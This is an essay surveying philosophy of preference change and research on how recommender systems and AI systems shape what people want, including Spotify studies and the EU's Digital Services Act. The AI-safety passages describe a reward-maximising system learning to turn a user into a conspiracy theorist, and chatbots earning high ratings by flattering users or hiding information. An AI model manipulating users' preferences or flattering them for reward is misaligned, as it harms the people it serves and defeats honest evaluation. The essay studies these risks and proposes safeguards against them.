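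Suppose the listener rates pop at 8 and jazz at 2 on a night when she wants to dance, and pop at 4 and jazz at 9 on a quiet night. She rates telephone hold music at 1 on any night. With both pop and jazz, her best option is worth 8 on a dancing night and 9 on a quiet one. With pop alone, her best option on a quiet night is worth only 4, and with jazz alone, her best option on a dancing night is worth only 2.

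| She goes from pop alone to | By inclusion | By counting | By her best option on each kind of night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop and jazz | More freedom | More freedom | More freedom |
| Jazz alone | No ranking | Equal | No ranking |
| Pop and hold music | More freedom | More freedom | Equal |
| Jazz and hold music | No ranking | More freedom | No ranking |

The last column looks the most sensible, since hold music adds nothing and a gain on quiet nights doesn't cancel a loss on dancing nights. It also explains why she might mind losing an option she doesn't currently want. Sen points out that, in standard theory, a consumer who lost every option except her favourite would be no worse off. That is hard to accept when someone's tastes have just changed, because they may change again.

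However, the method's ranking depends on which preferences we include. As Foster notes, if only one preference is possible, the method amounts to ranking sets by their best option. If the person might have any preference at all, it amounts to ranking them by inclusion, because any option could turn out to be her favorite. Using the method therefore requires a judgment about which preferences are worth allowing for.

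### Who decides what the options are worth?

Sen accepts that weighing capabilities against each other is "inescapably evaluational". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, what matters is being able to live a life one has "reason to value", which may differ from the life one happens to value. *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* describes a resulting dilemma. People's judgments about what is good for them depend heavily on influences they don't control. A theory that stays neutral about those judgments faces the charge of relativism, while one that ranks ways of living may let an elite impose its tastes on everyone else.

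Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including health, play, and the ability to form and examine one's own idea of a good life. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level in each, and to leave people free not to use them. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list. Crocker (2008), in *Critique of Alternatives*, reports that both rely on discussion to settle what is valuable. Nussbaum calls this discussion "cooperative critical discourse" and Sen calls it "public discussion".

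That is a good way to decide whether schools should teach music, but a poor way to decide whether one woman may let her love of pop go, because she shouldn't have to defend that choice at a public meeting. Adults can mostly judge such things for themselves if they know what they are likely to lose, but children can't. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) raise difficult questions about who should be in charge of children's education if its purpose is to correct badly formed preferences. The Amish fathers and the state of Wisconsin each wanted to be in charge, but both would have taught the children to read, so there is at least some agreement to start from.

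### Dewey and the expert burglar

In *Experience & Education* (1938), the American philosopher John Dewey proposed a test that seems to need less agreement about what is worthwhile. He calls an experience miseducative if it stops or distorts the growth of further experience. Drill can make a pupil skilful but leave her in a rut, and a series of lively but unconnected experiences can leave her scatterbrained. A spoilt child comes to expect everyone to cater to his whims and then can't cope with anything that takes effort. Giving a child more of what he already wants can therefore fail the test.

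Learning to speak and read clearly widens what a person can do, although neither is reversible. A child who learns to speak gains, in Dewey's words, "a new facility and new desire", and reading gives her still more to learn from.

Critics objected that growth can go in any direction, since a man may practise burglary until he is an expert. Dewey replied that the question is whether growth in that direction helps or hinders growth in general. He left the answer to his readers but evidently expected them to say that burglary hinders it. That is probably true of most burglars, who have to hide what they do and may spend years in prison. But a burglar might study metallurgy to open safes, art history to know what to steal, and Italian to talk to his buyers. By Dewey's test, he would be well educated. Dewey could say that the burglar stunts his victims' growth, and he does hold that all human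 experience is ultimately social, but his test as stated covers only the burglar's own development.

This is less damaging here than it was for Dewey, because a preference can be bad even if the person acquired it legitimately. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the effects of a change. The dean's brainwashing of Beth would pass if it made her a more curious philosopher who went on to learn Greek and logic.

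Dewey makes the educator the judge of growth because her greater experience lets her see where a pupil's experience is heading, but he warns her not to use this role to impose her views in disguise. He also recognizes that her own preferences have causes. Americans preferred democracy, he says, partly because schools, newspapers and churches had taught them to, and similar causes had led people elsewhere to prefer fascism. He therefore looks for a reason to prefer democracy, and finds one in the belief that it gives more people a better quality of experience. A fascist teacher would disagree about what "better" means, so Dewey's test still involves some argument about worth.

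### Becoming narrower and deeper

Serious tastes usually close off some things while opening others. Dewey observes that a person who becomes a lawyer or a doctor grows more sensitive to some things and relatively immune to others that would have interested her if she had chosen differently. Babies learning English similarly get better at it by ceasing to hear differences that English doesn't use. Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported in 1984 that babies from English-speaking homes could tell certain Hindi consonants apart at six to eight months, but that few could do so by ten to twelve months.

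Counting options can't settle whether a specialist has gained or lost options, because the count depends on how finely we divide them. A listener who gives up pop, folk and country for jazz has gone from three options to one. But if she can now tell apart swing, bebop, modal jazz and free jazz, which all used to sound like noise to her, she has gone from three to four. If we rank by inclusion instead, one set of options is larger only when it contains the other, so we can't rank her old and new options at all.

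Sen quotes Marx's hope for a society in which he could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner, without ever becoming a hunter, fisherman or critic. This freedom is attractive, but a person who never became a fisherman would miss some pleasures that only fishermen can have.

It therefore seems wrong to object to a change just because it narrows what someone can do. It is more useful to ask whether she chose to specialise, whether she can still leave, and whether she could take up something new if she did. Ann, who works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, could cut her hours next year and learn to sail. A girl who has trained as a figure skater for six hours a day since she was seven, with little schooling, will find it much harder to start again when she retires at 25. Her coaches can make that easier by ensuring that she also goes to school while she is still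 skating.

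## How could an AI system's effect on preferences be measured and limited?

A skating coach can notice that a girl is missing school and shorten her training. Software that recommends videos also affects what people want, but it responds only to what its designers measure, usually whether people click and keep watching. Some computer scientists have tried to measure and limit its effect on people's preferences.

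### Why changing people can pay

Designers often train such software by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number the designers supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and in each round a system can leave him alone or show him conspiracy videos. He rates being left alone at 10 and the videos at −100. But watching the videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

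Over three rounds, leaving Bob alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him the videos earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system trained to maximise the total will learn to convert him, even though nobody told it to and he hated the idea at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than it could be without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

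Designers could make the system plan only one step ahead, so that it would never benefit from changing a user's preferences. That removes some bad incentives but leaves others. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses readers' trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

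### The call for a science of preference change

Franklin and colleagues argued in 2022 for a new field they called Preference Science. Companies infer what people like from what they click, then show them more of it. But people also come to like things by doing them, so their clicks partly reflect the company's own influence.

Franklin and colleagues proposed a simple map of causes, where people's preferences depend on the setting in which they choose, what they are able to do and what they have already done, and behaviour in turn affects all of these. Finley's feed put jazz at the top of the screen, Finley watched it and learned to follow it, and each step made the next more likely. Franklin and colleagues wanted experiments that vary these causes and measure preferences, not just behaviour. They also wanted researchers to study people's meta-preferences, because without knowing these,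 no one can tell a permissible change from manipulation.

The map has no equations, and measurement remains a serious problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rational she is. Finley, still watching videos at two in the morning, may love them or may be unable to stop. Anyone who estimates preferences from viewing records has to make an assumption about which is true.

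### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way for a company to predict what a new recommender would do to its users before releasing it:

1. The company collects records of what its existing recommenders showed people and what they picked.
2. It trains a model to estimate each person's preferences from that history, and checks the estimates against the person's next choice. This step assumes a rule linking preferences to choices, such as that people pick things more often the more they like them.
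3. It runs the new recommender on simulated users. The model estimates a user's preferences, simulates a choice from what the new recommender would show, adds that choice to the history, and repeats.

The company then needs to know how far the predicted preferences have moved. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person rates the items she picked with how she would have rated them under preferences the designers trust:

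shift = sum over time of (rating by her new preferences − rating by the trusted preferences)

If Finley rates a jazz video 9 and would otherwise have rated it 4, that video adds 5 to the shift. Carroll and colleagues use either a person's initial preferences or those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random as the trusted preferences. They call the second kind natural shifts. They can also include ratings based on both sets of trusted preferences in the reward, which penalises a recommender for moving people away from them.

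The test used simulated users who started with similar tastes. The simulation was designed so that users with certain other tastes were more predictable, and so easier to please, which gave a far-sighted recommender a reason to push users towards those tastes. The table shows the average total rating of the items users picked.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random items |
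|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender pleased its users most when judged by the tastes it had given them, but what they were watching was worthless by their original tastes. The penalty corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent, and the penalised recommender got less engagement than the short-sighted one. A company that depends on engagement would need some other reason to adopt the penalty.

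Those figures come from the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could see. Carroll and colleagues still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one when they used estimates instead. But the estimates overstated the score of the unpenalised recommender, which most needed checking. Summed over the three kinds of rating, an unpenalised recommender trained on the estimates had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. The estimate for the penalised recommender was close to its true score.

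The choice of trusted preferences matters as much as the accuracy of the estimates. Daniel would probably never have come to love jazz from a stream of random videos, so this measure would count his weeks of listening as a large shift. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will flag some harmless ones. A company can use the method to find changes to look into, but somebody still has to judge them.

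### Whose ratings should count?

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks what the system should aim for even if designers knew everyone's preferences perfectly. Its model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards. Normally the reward rule is fixed. Here the person's preferences, written θ, change along with the state of the world s, and the system's action a affects both:

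T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world will be in state s′ and the person will have preferences θ′ at the next step. Each θ has its own ratings of everything that could happen. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods, so their model may not distinguish a woman who has learned something about jazz from one who has come to want it.

Suppose a system can leave a listener as she is or turn her into a jazz lover, and her ratings are as follows.

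| | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 5 | 3 |
| Her changed preferences | 4 | 9 |

If her initial preferences count, the system should leave her alone, because she initially rates being left alone at 5 and being changed at 3. If her final preferences count, the system should change her, because she would end up rating the result at 9 if changed and at 5 if left alone.

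Both rules have bad consequences in other cases. Counting final preferences rewards a system for manipulating people, as long as they end up pleased. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding something. Counting initial preferences can trap people. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

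Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious rule. A policy, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation, is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

EU_θ is a policy's expected total rating under preferences θ. Changing the listener's preferences rates higher than leaving them alone under her changed preferences (9 against 4), but lower under her initial ones (3 against 5). The rule therefore requires the system to leave her preferences alone.

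The rule would also forbid a music lesson. Ruth might rate playing outside at 5 and practising the violin at 3. If she comes to love the violin, she might rate a childhood without it at 4 and the one she had at 9. These are the same numbers as before, so her parents would have to let her play outside. The rule could forbid even a keen pupil's lessons, because all her possible later selves have to agree, and there may be some chance that she will end up hating the violin and wishing she had never started.

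Carroll and colleagues admit that under this rule doing nothing will often be the only acceptable policy, and say this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That question is sensible for a feed nobody asked for, but less so for tutoring software, whose purpose is to change the pupil. Carroll and colleagues themselves give educational assistants as an example of beneficial influence.

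They compare eight rules altogether. The others include counting the preferences a person has at each moment, those she would have developed without the system, and a single set that the designers consider correct. They conclude that every rule either risks encouraging bad influence or is too cautious to be much use.

In Carroll and colleagues' most important example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Personal trainer software can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she is energetic. They give Diana the same ratings as Bob. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana and would stop the feed from converting Bob, but no rule based only on the ratings can do both.

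Arguably, the model leaves out facts that would separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that designers could list all such facts and get people to rate them. Some are fairly easy to find out, though, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer, whether Bob's videos contained lies, and whether each of them can switch the system off. Carroll and colleagues also suggest extending the model so that people can rate the change from one set of preferences to another, which would record Bob's objection to being converted.

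### Five constraints

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, accept the 2024 model but think the rule about inaction would make most systems useless. They say that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit it instead of trying to prevent it. They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values. A system should try to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

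- **Inner coherence.** It should not set the layers against each other for long, as when somebody works longer hours to support a family and never sees them.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person should not wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
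- **Empowerment.** When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is a form of later approval, which a thorough enough manipulator can produce. Bounded influence is meant to catch that manipulator. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under some baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

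Here d is a measure of distance and t is the time. The policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap is larger than a limit δ_max:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Suppose Finley would spend 10 per cent of viewing time on jazz under the baseline, but spends 20, 30 and 40 per cent on it in the first three weeks with the feed. The gaps are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 60. A total budget of 50 points would rule this out, and so would a limit of 25 points in any one week.

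The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe δ_max as a limit on speed, but Δ(t) measures how far Finley is from the baseline. A limit of 25 would allow a jump of 24 points overnight and forbid a drift of 30 points over ten years. The budget also counts a lasting taste again every week, so a steady gap of 10 points would use up a budget of 50 in five weeks. And because the formula compares averages, it might show no gap for a feed that was equally likely to make Finley love jazz or hate it. Designers could fix all of these problems, for instance by measuring the change from one week to the next.

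The baseline is the more promising part of the idea. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. The music software would then pass if it changed a pupil's tastes about as much as a good teacher would. But this assumes that the teacher's influence is acceptable, and teachers differ. Software that matched a violin teacher who sneers at pop music would stay within its limits and still make pupils contemptuous of it. Kanwal and Tran also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since the system may need to intervene to help them.

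Epistemic integrity is easier to state. If ε(b) is the error in a belief b that influences the person's preferences, then

E[ε(b at t + 1)] ≤ ε(b at t), for every such belief

so the system should not be expected to increase the error. One way to measure error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability a person gives to a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he could pick out his favourite cola in a blind tasting, and in fact he can't. His error is 0.6² = 0.36. If advertisements raise his confidence to 80 per cent, it becomes 0.64, and they have broken the rule.

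This is stricter than a ban on lying, because it also covers a feed that misleads people with carefully chosen truths. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual mistakes, not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is weak. It would not cover influence that bypasses belief, such as the drugs that Elsa's cult gave her.

### Measuring options in bits

Kanwal and Tran describe empowerment only in words, as how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, defined it as the most information that a person's actions could carry about the outcome:

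empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the available actions. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A radio with four buttons and four stations gives the listener 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons play the same station, her empowerment is zero.

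The measure is useful for judging how easily someone can give up a habit. A person who can smoke or stop at will can reliably bring about either outcome, which gives 1 bit. If an attempt to quit succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, as is roughly true without help, the measure falls to about 0.02 bits, because the smoker can choose to try but has almost no control over the outcome.

Like counting options, the measure ignores what the options are worth. It can also miss changes in the person. A measure based only on which record was playing would have given Daniel the same score before and after he came to love jazz. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and say that a system must also consider its effect on people's beliefs and preferences, but they don't say how to include this in the formula.

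They also acknowledge that they don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, or how to measure conflict between layers, regret or distance. They leave open the baseline, the budget, the other tolerances and the method for estimating factual error. Until someone chooses these, no one can use the constraints to approve or reject an actual system.

### What happens when researchers ask real people

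Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 method only on simulated users, and they leave realistic tests of the 2024 model to future work. Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. Research on real people shows how hard it would be to measure a shift in preferences.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer to the repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

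People can change their answers even when no AI system is trying to influence them. If a user answered 15 per cent of questions differently after a month with a new feed, the feed might have had no effect. Random changes tend to cancel out across thousands of people, so a company could still detect an average shift by comparing users of the new feed with similar people who don't have it. A limit on how far the feed may move one person would be much harder to enforce. Choices about kidneys may also be more or less stable than tastes in music, so researchers would have to measure the ordinary variation separately for each kind of preference.

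Franklin and colleagues point out that researchers inside technology companies could run such comparisons, because they have the data and can quickly change what users see. Franklin and colleagues want ethical and legal rules in place first, which seems right, since such an experiment works by changing what some participants want.

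## Can recommender systems broaden taste?

A company that wants its feed to widen people's tastes has to change how the feed ranks things. Many feeds rank by predicted engagement, meaning how likely someone is to play, click or keep watching. Suppose a streaming service has ten places to fill and expects a listener to play 60 per cent of the pop songs it offers and 10 per cent of the jazz. Ten pop songs should earn 6 plays, while eight pop songs and two jazz tracks should earn only 5 (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1), so the service offers her ten pop songs. It then learns which pop songs she likes best but nothing about whether she might come to like jazz. She might have done so after hearing it ten times, as people often do with unfamiliar music, but a ranking based on today's plays doesn't account for that. The same ranking can also draw someone deep into one new interest, as Finley's feed did.

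Engineers can design recommender systems to offer more variety. Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, found that models tuned to satisfy Spotify's listeners recommended less varied music. They considered remedies such as mixing in songs from a more varied list or making variety part of the reward the model is trained to maximize.

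A service can also wait longer before it judges a recommendation. In 2023 Thomas McDonald, Lucas Maystre and colleagues, working with Spotify, described a way to choose podcasts by how often people return to them over two months. A jazz programme that someone slowly grows to love would score well on this measure, but so would one that they play compulsively and wish they could stop playing. Asking people what they want to see avoids that problem but may create another. When Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) reordered Twitter users' feeds by what the users said they wanted, the posts shown were less angry, but more of them came from the users' own political side.

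### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify tested personalized podcast recommendations on subscribers who had never played a podcast on Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 852,937 people in 17 countries. For two weeks, they all had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. About half, chosen at random, saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The rest saw ten that a model had picked for them based on their music listening and demographic details.

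The personal picks raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9 per cent, though from a low base of about 0.08 per person. The increase came from people who would otherwise not have played any. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated each listener's Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(sum over categories of share × ln share)

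Someone who divides her listening equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69 for variety. She scores 0.33 if 90 per cent of her listening is comedy, and 0 if all of it is. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. But the recommendations also changed who played podcasts, and newcomers may have tried only one, which would lower the average. Holtz and colleagues estimated that variety also fell among people who would have listened with or without the recommendations. Listeners also became less alike, and a measure of the differences between them rose by 6 per cent.

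However, if we include the people who played nothing, who score 0, average entropy across everyone in the experiment rose by 21 per cent. Someone who had never played a podcast and now plays three about football has a narrow taste in podcasts, but her interests overall have probably not narrowed.

The experiment is better evidence about clicks than about tastes. People with personal picks also played about 10 per cent more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page, so they may have started looking for podcasts themselves. But the effects shrank quickly once the two weeks were over, and some disappeared. Spotify took the personalised row away for a while before giving it to everyone in late May, which would have hidden any lasting difference from then on.

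### Choosing for oneself

A second Spotify study covers a longer period but wasn't an experiment for the most part. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed the listening of more than 100 million people in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that people often put on the same playlist lie close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the centre of all her listening:

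score = (sum over songs of plays × similarity to the centre) / total plays

A listener who plays one song all month scores 1. If she instead divides her time equally between two songs whose directions in the space are at right angles, she scores about 0.71. Lower scores therefore mean more varied listening.

Anderson and colleagues compared the music people chose themselves with the music that came from personalised playlists, radio stations and playlists made by Spotify's editors. The vast majority of listeners heard more varied music when they chose it themselves. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had also moved away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists.

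That doesn't prove that recommendations narrow taste. People may turn to them when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they are curious. The comparison also doesn't show what people would hear without streaming. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta and colleagues, which found that people who took up streaming listened to more music, and to more varied music. Other field experiments have had mixed results. Claussen and colleagues (2019) found, as in the podcast experiment, that personalisation on a news website narrowed what each person read, even in sections that weren't personalised. But Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that with recommendations, the variety of each person's purchases stayed the same or rose slightly, while different people's purchases became more alike.

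Spotify may have a commercial reason to encourage varied listening. Among equally active users, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave, and free users with varied tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. But this may be because keen music lovers both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. If so, broadening other people's tastes would not make them stay.

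### Recommending things people may hate

In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson proposed recommender systems for "self-actualisation", which would help people to develop, explore and understand their own tastes. As well as the items with the highest predicted ratings, such a system would offer separate lists of things it predicts the user will hate, things it can't make a prediction about, things that hardly anyone has tried yet, and things that divide people with similar tastes.

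If a listener plays a song from a list of things the system predicts she will hate, and loves it, she learns something about herself and corrects the system's prediction. If she does hate it, she may learn why. Lists like this come close to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of discovery. They are also transparent, because each is labeled with the reason its items were included.

There is little evidence about whether such lists work. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, a 2017 follow-up, presents a research plan but no results. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) still counts self-actualisation among the uses researchers have largely neglected.

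Some smaller studies have tested parts of the idea. Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Reading news with a purpose*, showed people an explanation of the profile that software had built from their reading, along with a goal such as broadening their horizons. The goal influenced which articles they intended to read, but people don't always read what they intend to. Khan, Herder and Kaya (2025), in *Effects of Representation Nudges on the Perception of Playlist Recommendations*, examined labels that drew attention to minority groups in playlists. Some people changed their playlists, particularly when the change suited tastes they already had. Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026) say it is not yet known whether explaining that a list is meant to be fair changes people's musical preferences, and that earlier research gives some indication that it may not.

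### Six weeks with a new genre

Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen, researchers in the Netherlands, have tested tools for exploring unfamiliar music genres. In a 2021 experiment, people tended to choose genres close to their existing tastes, but chose more distant ones when those came first in the list. They could then move a slider between songs typical of the genre and songs close to their own taste. The slider's starting position affected where people left it. The experiment lasted only one session, so it couldn't show whether anyone's taste had changed.

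Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, therefore followed listeners for six weeks. Each participant picked one of 13 genres that she was curious about, most often classical. The software gave each song in that genre a score:

score = w × match with her taste + (1 − w) × how typical it is of the genre

Suppose a quiet piano piece scores 0.9 for matching a listener's taste and 0.3 for being typical, and a symphony scores 0.2 and 0.9. When w, the weight on matching taste, is 0.8, the piano piece ranks higher, with 0.78 to the symphony's 0.34. When w is 0.2, the symphony ranks higher, with 0.76 to 0.42. Participants began with a playlist made at one of these two settings, assigned at random, and could use the slider in three later sessions. A chart showed them how far the playlist was from their usual music. They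 received £1 a session. At least two sessions were completed by 338 people, and 251 completed all four.

The starting playlist influenced where people set the slider in the second session, but the effect then faded, and on average they settled at about 0.6. The share who listened to their playlist more than once fell from 86 per cent at first to 55 per cent by the third playlist. People found the later playlists closer to their taste and slightly more helpful, but not more satisfying.

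By the end, participants' most-played songs on Spotify had moved 0.034 towards the genre they had picked, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Liang and Willemsen can't tell whether the tool caused this, because the study had no control group. People whose listening happened to be unusually far from classical music in February might have drifted back towards it by March anyway. The playlist songs, which participants had agreed to listen to, may also have counted among their most-played songs.

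Comparing the two starting playlists gives stronger evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. People who started with songs typical of the genre moved further towards it than people who started with songs close to their own taste, so the tool probably affected what people listened to. To show that it affected their taste, Liang and Willemsen would have had to check whether participants still played classical music months later, when nobody was paying them, and whether they enjoyed it.

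*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring taste because it examined attitudes, not just clicks. For 12 weeks, 110 people from southern Europe, most of whom didn't know or like electronic music, received daily recommendations of varied electronic tracks. They became more open to listening to electronic music, although after 12 weeks in a study about it, they may have felt that they ought to sound open to it.

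### A path from one genre to another

Liang and Willemsen's listeners went straight to their new genre, whereas Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, tried leading people there in small steps. Their software links each song to the ten most similar ones, then finds chains of songs that run from music the listener likes to the centre of the genre she wants to explore.

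The software also estimates how likely she is to enjoy each chain, and updates the estimate as she rates songs. Every chain starts with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike, so its first estimate is 50 per cent. If she likes a song, its chain has two likes out of three, or 67 per cent. Chains with similar songs at that point get part of the credit. If the similarity is 0.8, the similar chain's estimate becomes 1.8 out of 2.8, or 64 per cent. The software favours chains with high estimates but sometimes tries others.

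Each participant chose a target genre and rated six batches of 20 songs within two weeks. Six participants got songs from the new genre straight away, eight followed chains that were not adjusted for their ratings, and seven followed chains that the software did adjust.

| Average result | Straight to the genre | Small steps (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.3 | 44.8 |
| Share of the new genre's songs liked | 12% | 34% |
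| Liking for the genre at the end (7-point scale) | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The first row is weak evidence because people on the gradual path began with music close to what they already liked. The other rows are stronger evidence. People who went straight to the genre liked it more at first, but their liking quickly faded, while liking rose steadily in the other two groups. Adjusting to people's ratings seemed to help a bit more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

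Only 21 of the 30 people who began the study finished it, some worked for the music video company that supplied the data, and there was no follow-up. Still, the result fits other evidence, because repeated exposure does little to make people like things they strongly dislike, and a gradual path might keep a listener from developing such a dislike.

### Asking in words

Newer recommenders let people type what they want. In December 2025 Spotify began testing playlists that subscribers control with written instructions, starting in New Zealand. A listener could ask for jazz that would suit someone who likes sad pop songs, and exclude anything she has already heard. Unlike a slider, written instructions let her set a goal that no engineer anticipated.

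Language models can also reorder a feed to fit a written description. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used one in a browser extension that reordered posts on X, without the company's help, for 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. Over ten days, seeing more or less partisan hostility shifted people's feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This change in attitudes was small, and partisan hostility is easier to describe in writing than a taste for jazz.

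Written requests work best for people who know what to ask for. Callard's music student couldn't say what she hoped to get from her class, and a beginner who types "good classical music" will probably get the same pieces as everyone else. The company also decides how its model interprets vague requests such as "something more adventurous". No long trial seems to have shown yet that people who steer a recommender this way end up with wider tastes.

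### Feeds without a profile

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives people some control over their feeds. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch easily between them.

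Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The rule covers services such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but Spotify was not among the first group that the European Commission designated in 2023. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option on Facebook and Instagram easier to find and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed.

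The law lets people opt out of a profiled feed but doesn't require the alternative to be varied. A list of the most popular videos in Belgium would comply. Spotify's comparison group saw something fairly similar, and its listeners played a wider mix of podcasts, but fewer of them tried any podcasts.

Evidence from social media is also mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more posts from moderate friends on Facebook, but more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes hardly changed.

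### Who decides what counts as broader?

A service that tries to broaden people's tastes needs some idea of what a broader taste is. It might count a move from pop to classical music as progress and the opposite move as decline, and Bourdieu's work suggests it would then be promoting the tastes of the dominant class. This looks paternalistic, since the company would be steering adults towards what it thinks is good for them. Nonnemaker and colleagues worry that a company that chooses the genre could use the gradual path to promote sponsored music, or whatever earns it the most.

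The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is to let users set the goal, as participants in both genre studies did when they chose what to explore. If someone asks for help learning to like classical music, helping her is no more paternalistic than teaching her the violin.

This is a good reply for people who set a goal, but many never will. They still need some kind of feed, and ranking by engagement is also a choice the company makes for them. The company could leave their main feed alone and add a separate, honestly labeled row of unfamiliar things that they could ignore or remove. That would be closer to a friend's invitation than to a hidden attempt to change them.

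A company can also influence the goals people set. Liang and Willemsen put the most distant genres at the top of their list to encourage exploration, and participants mostly picked from the upper half. A streaming service could do the same with the genres that cost it the least in royalties. People should therefore be able to see the whole list in an order they choose, and to change their minds later. If a listener sets out to learn about classical music and is still bored after a month, the service should let her drop the goal and stop recommending symphonies.

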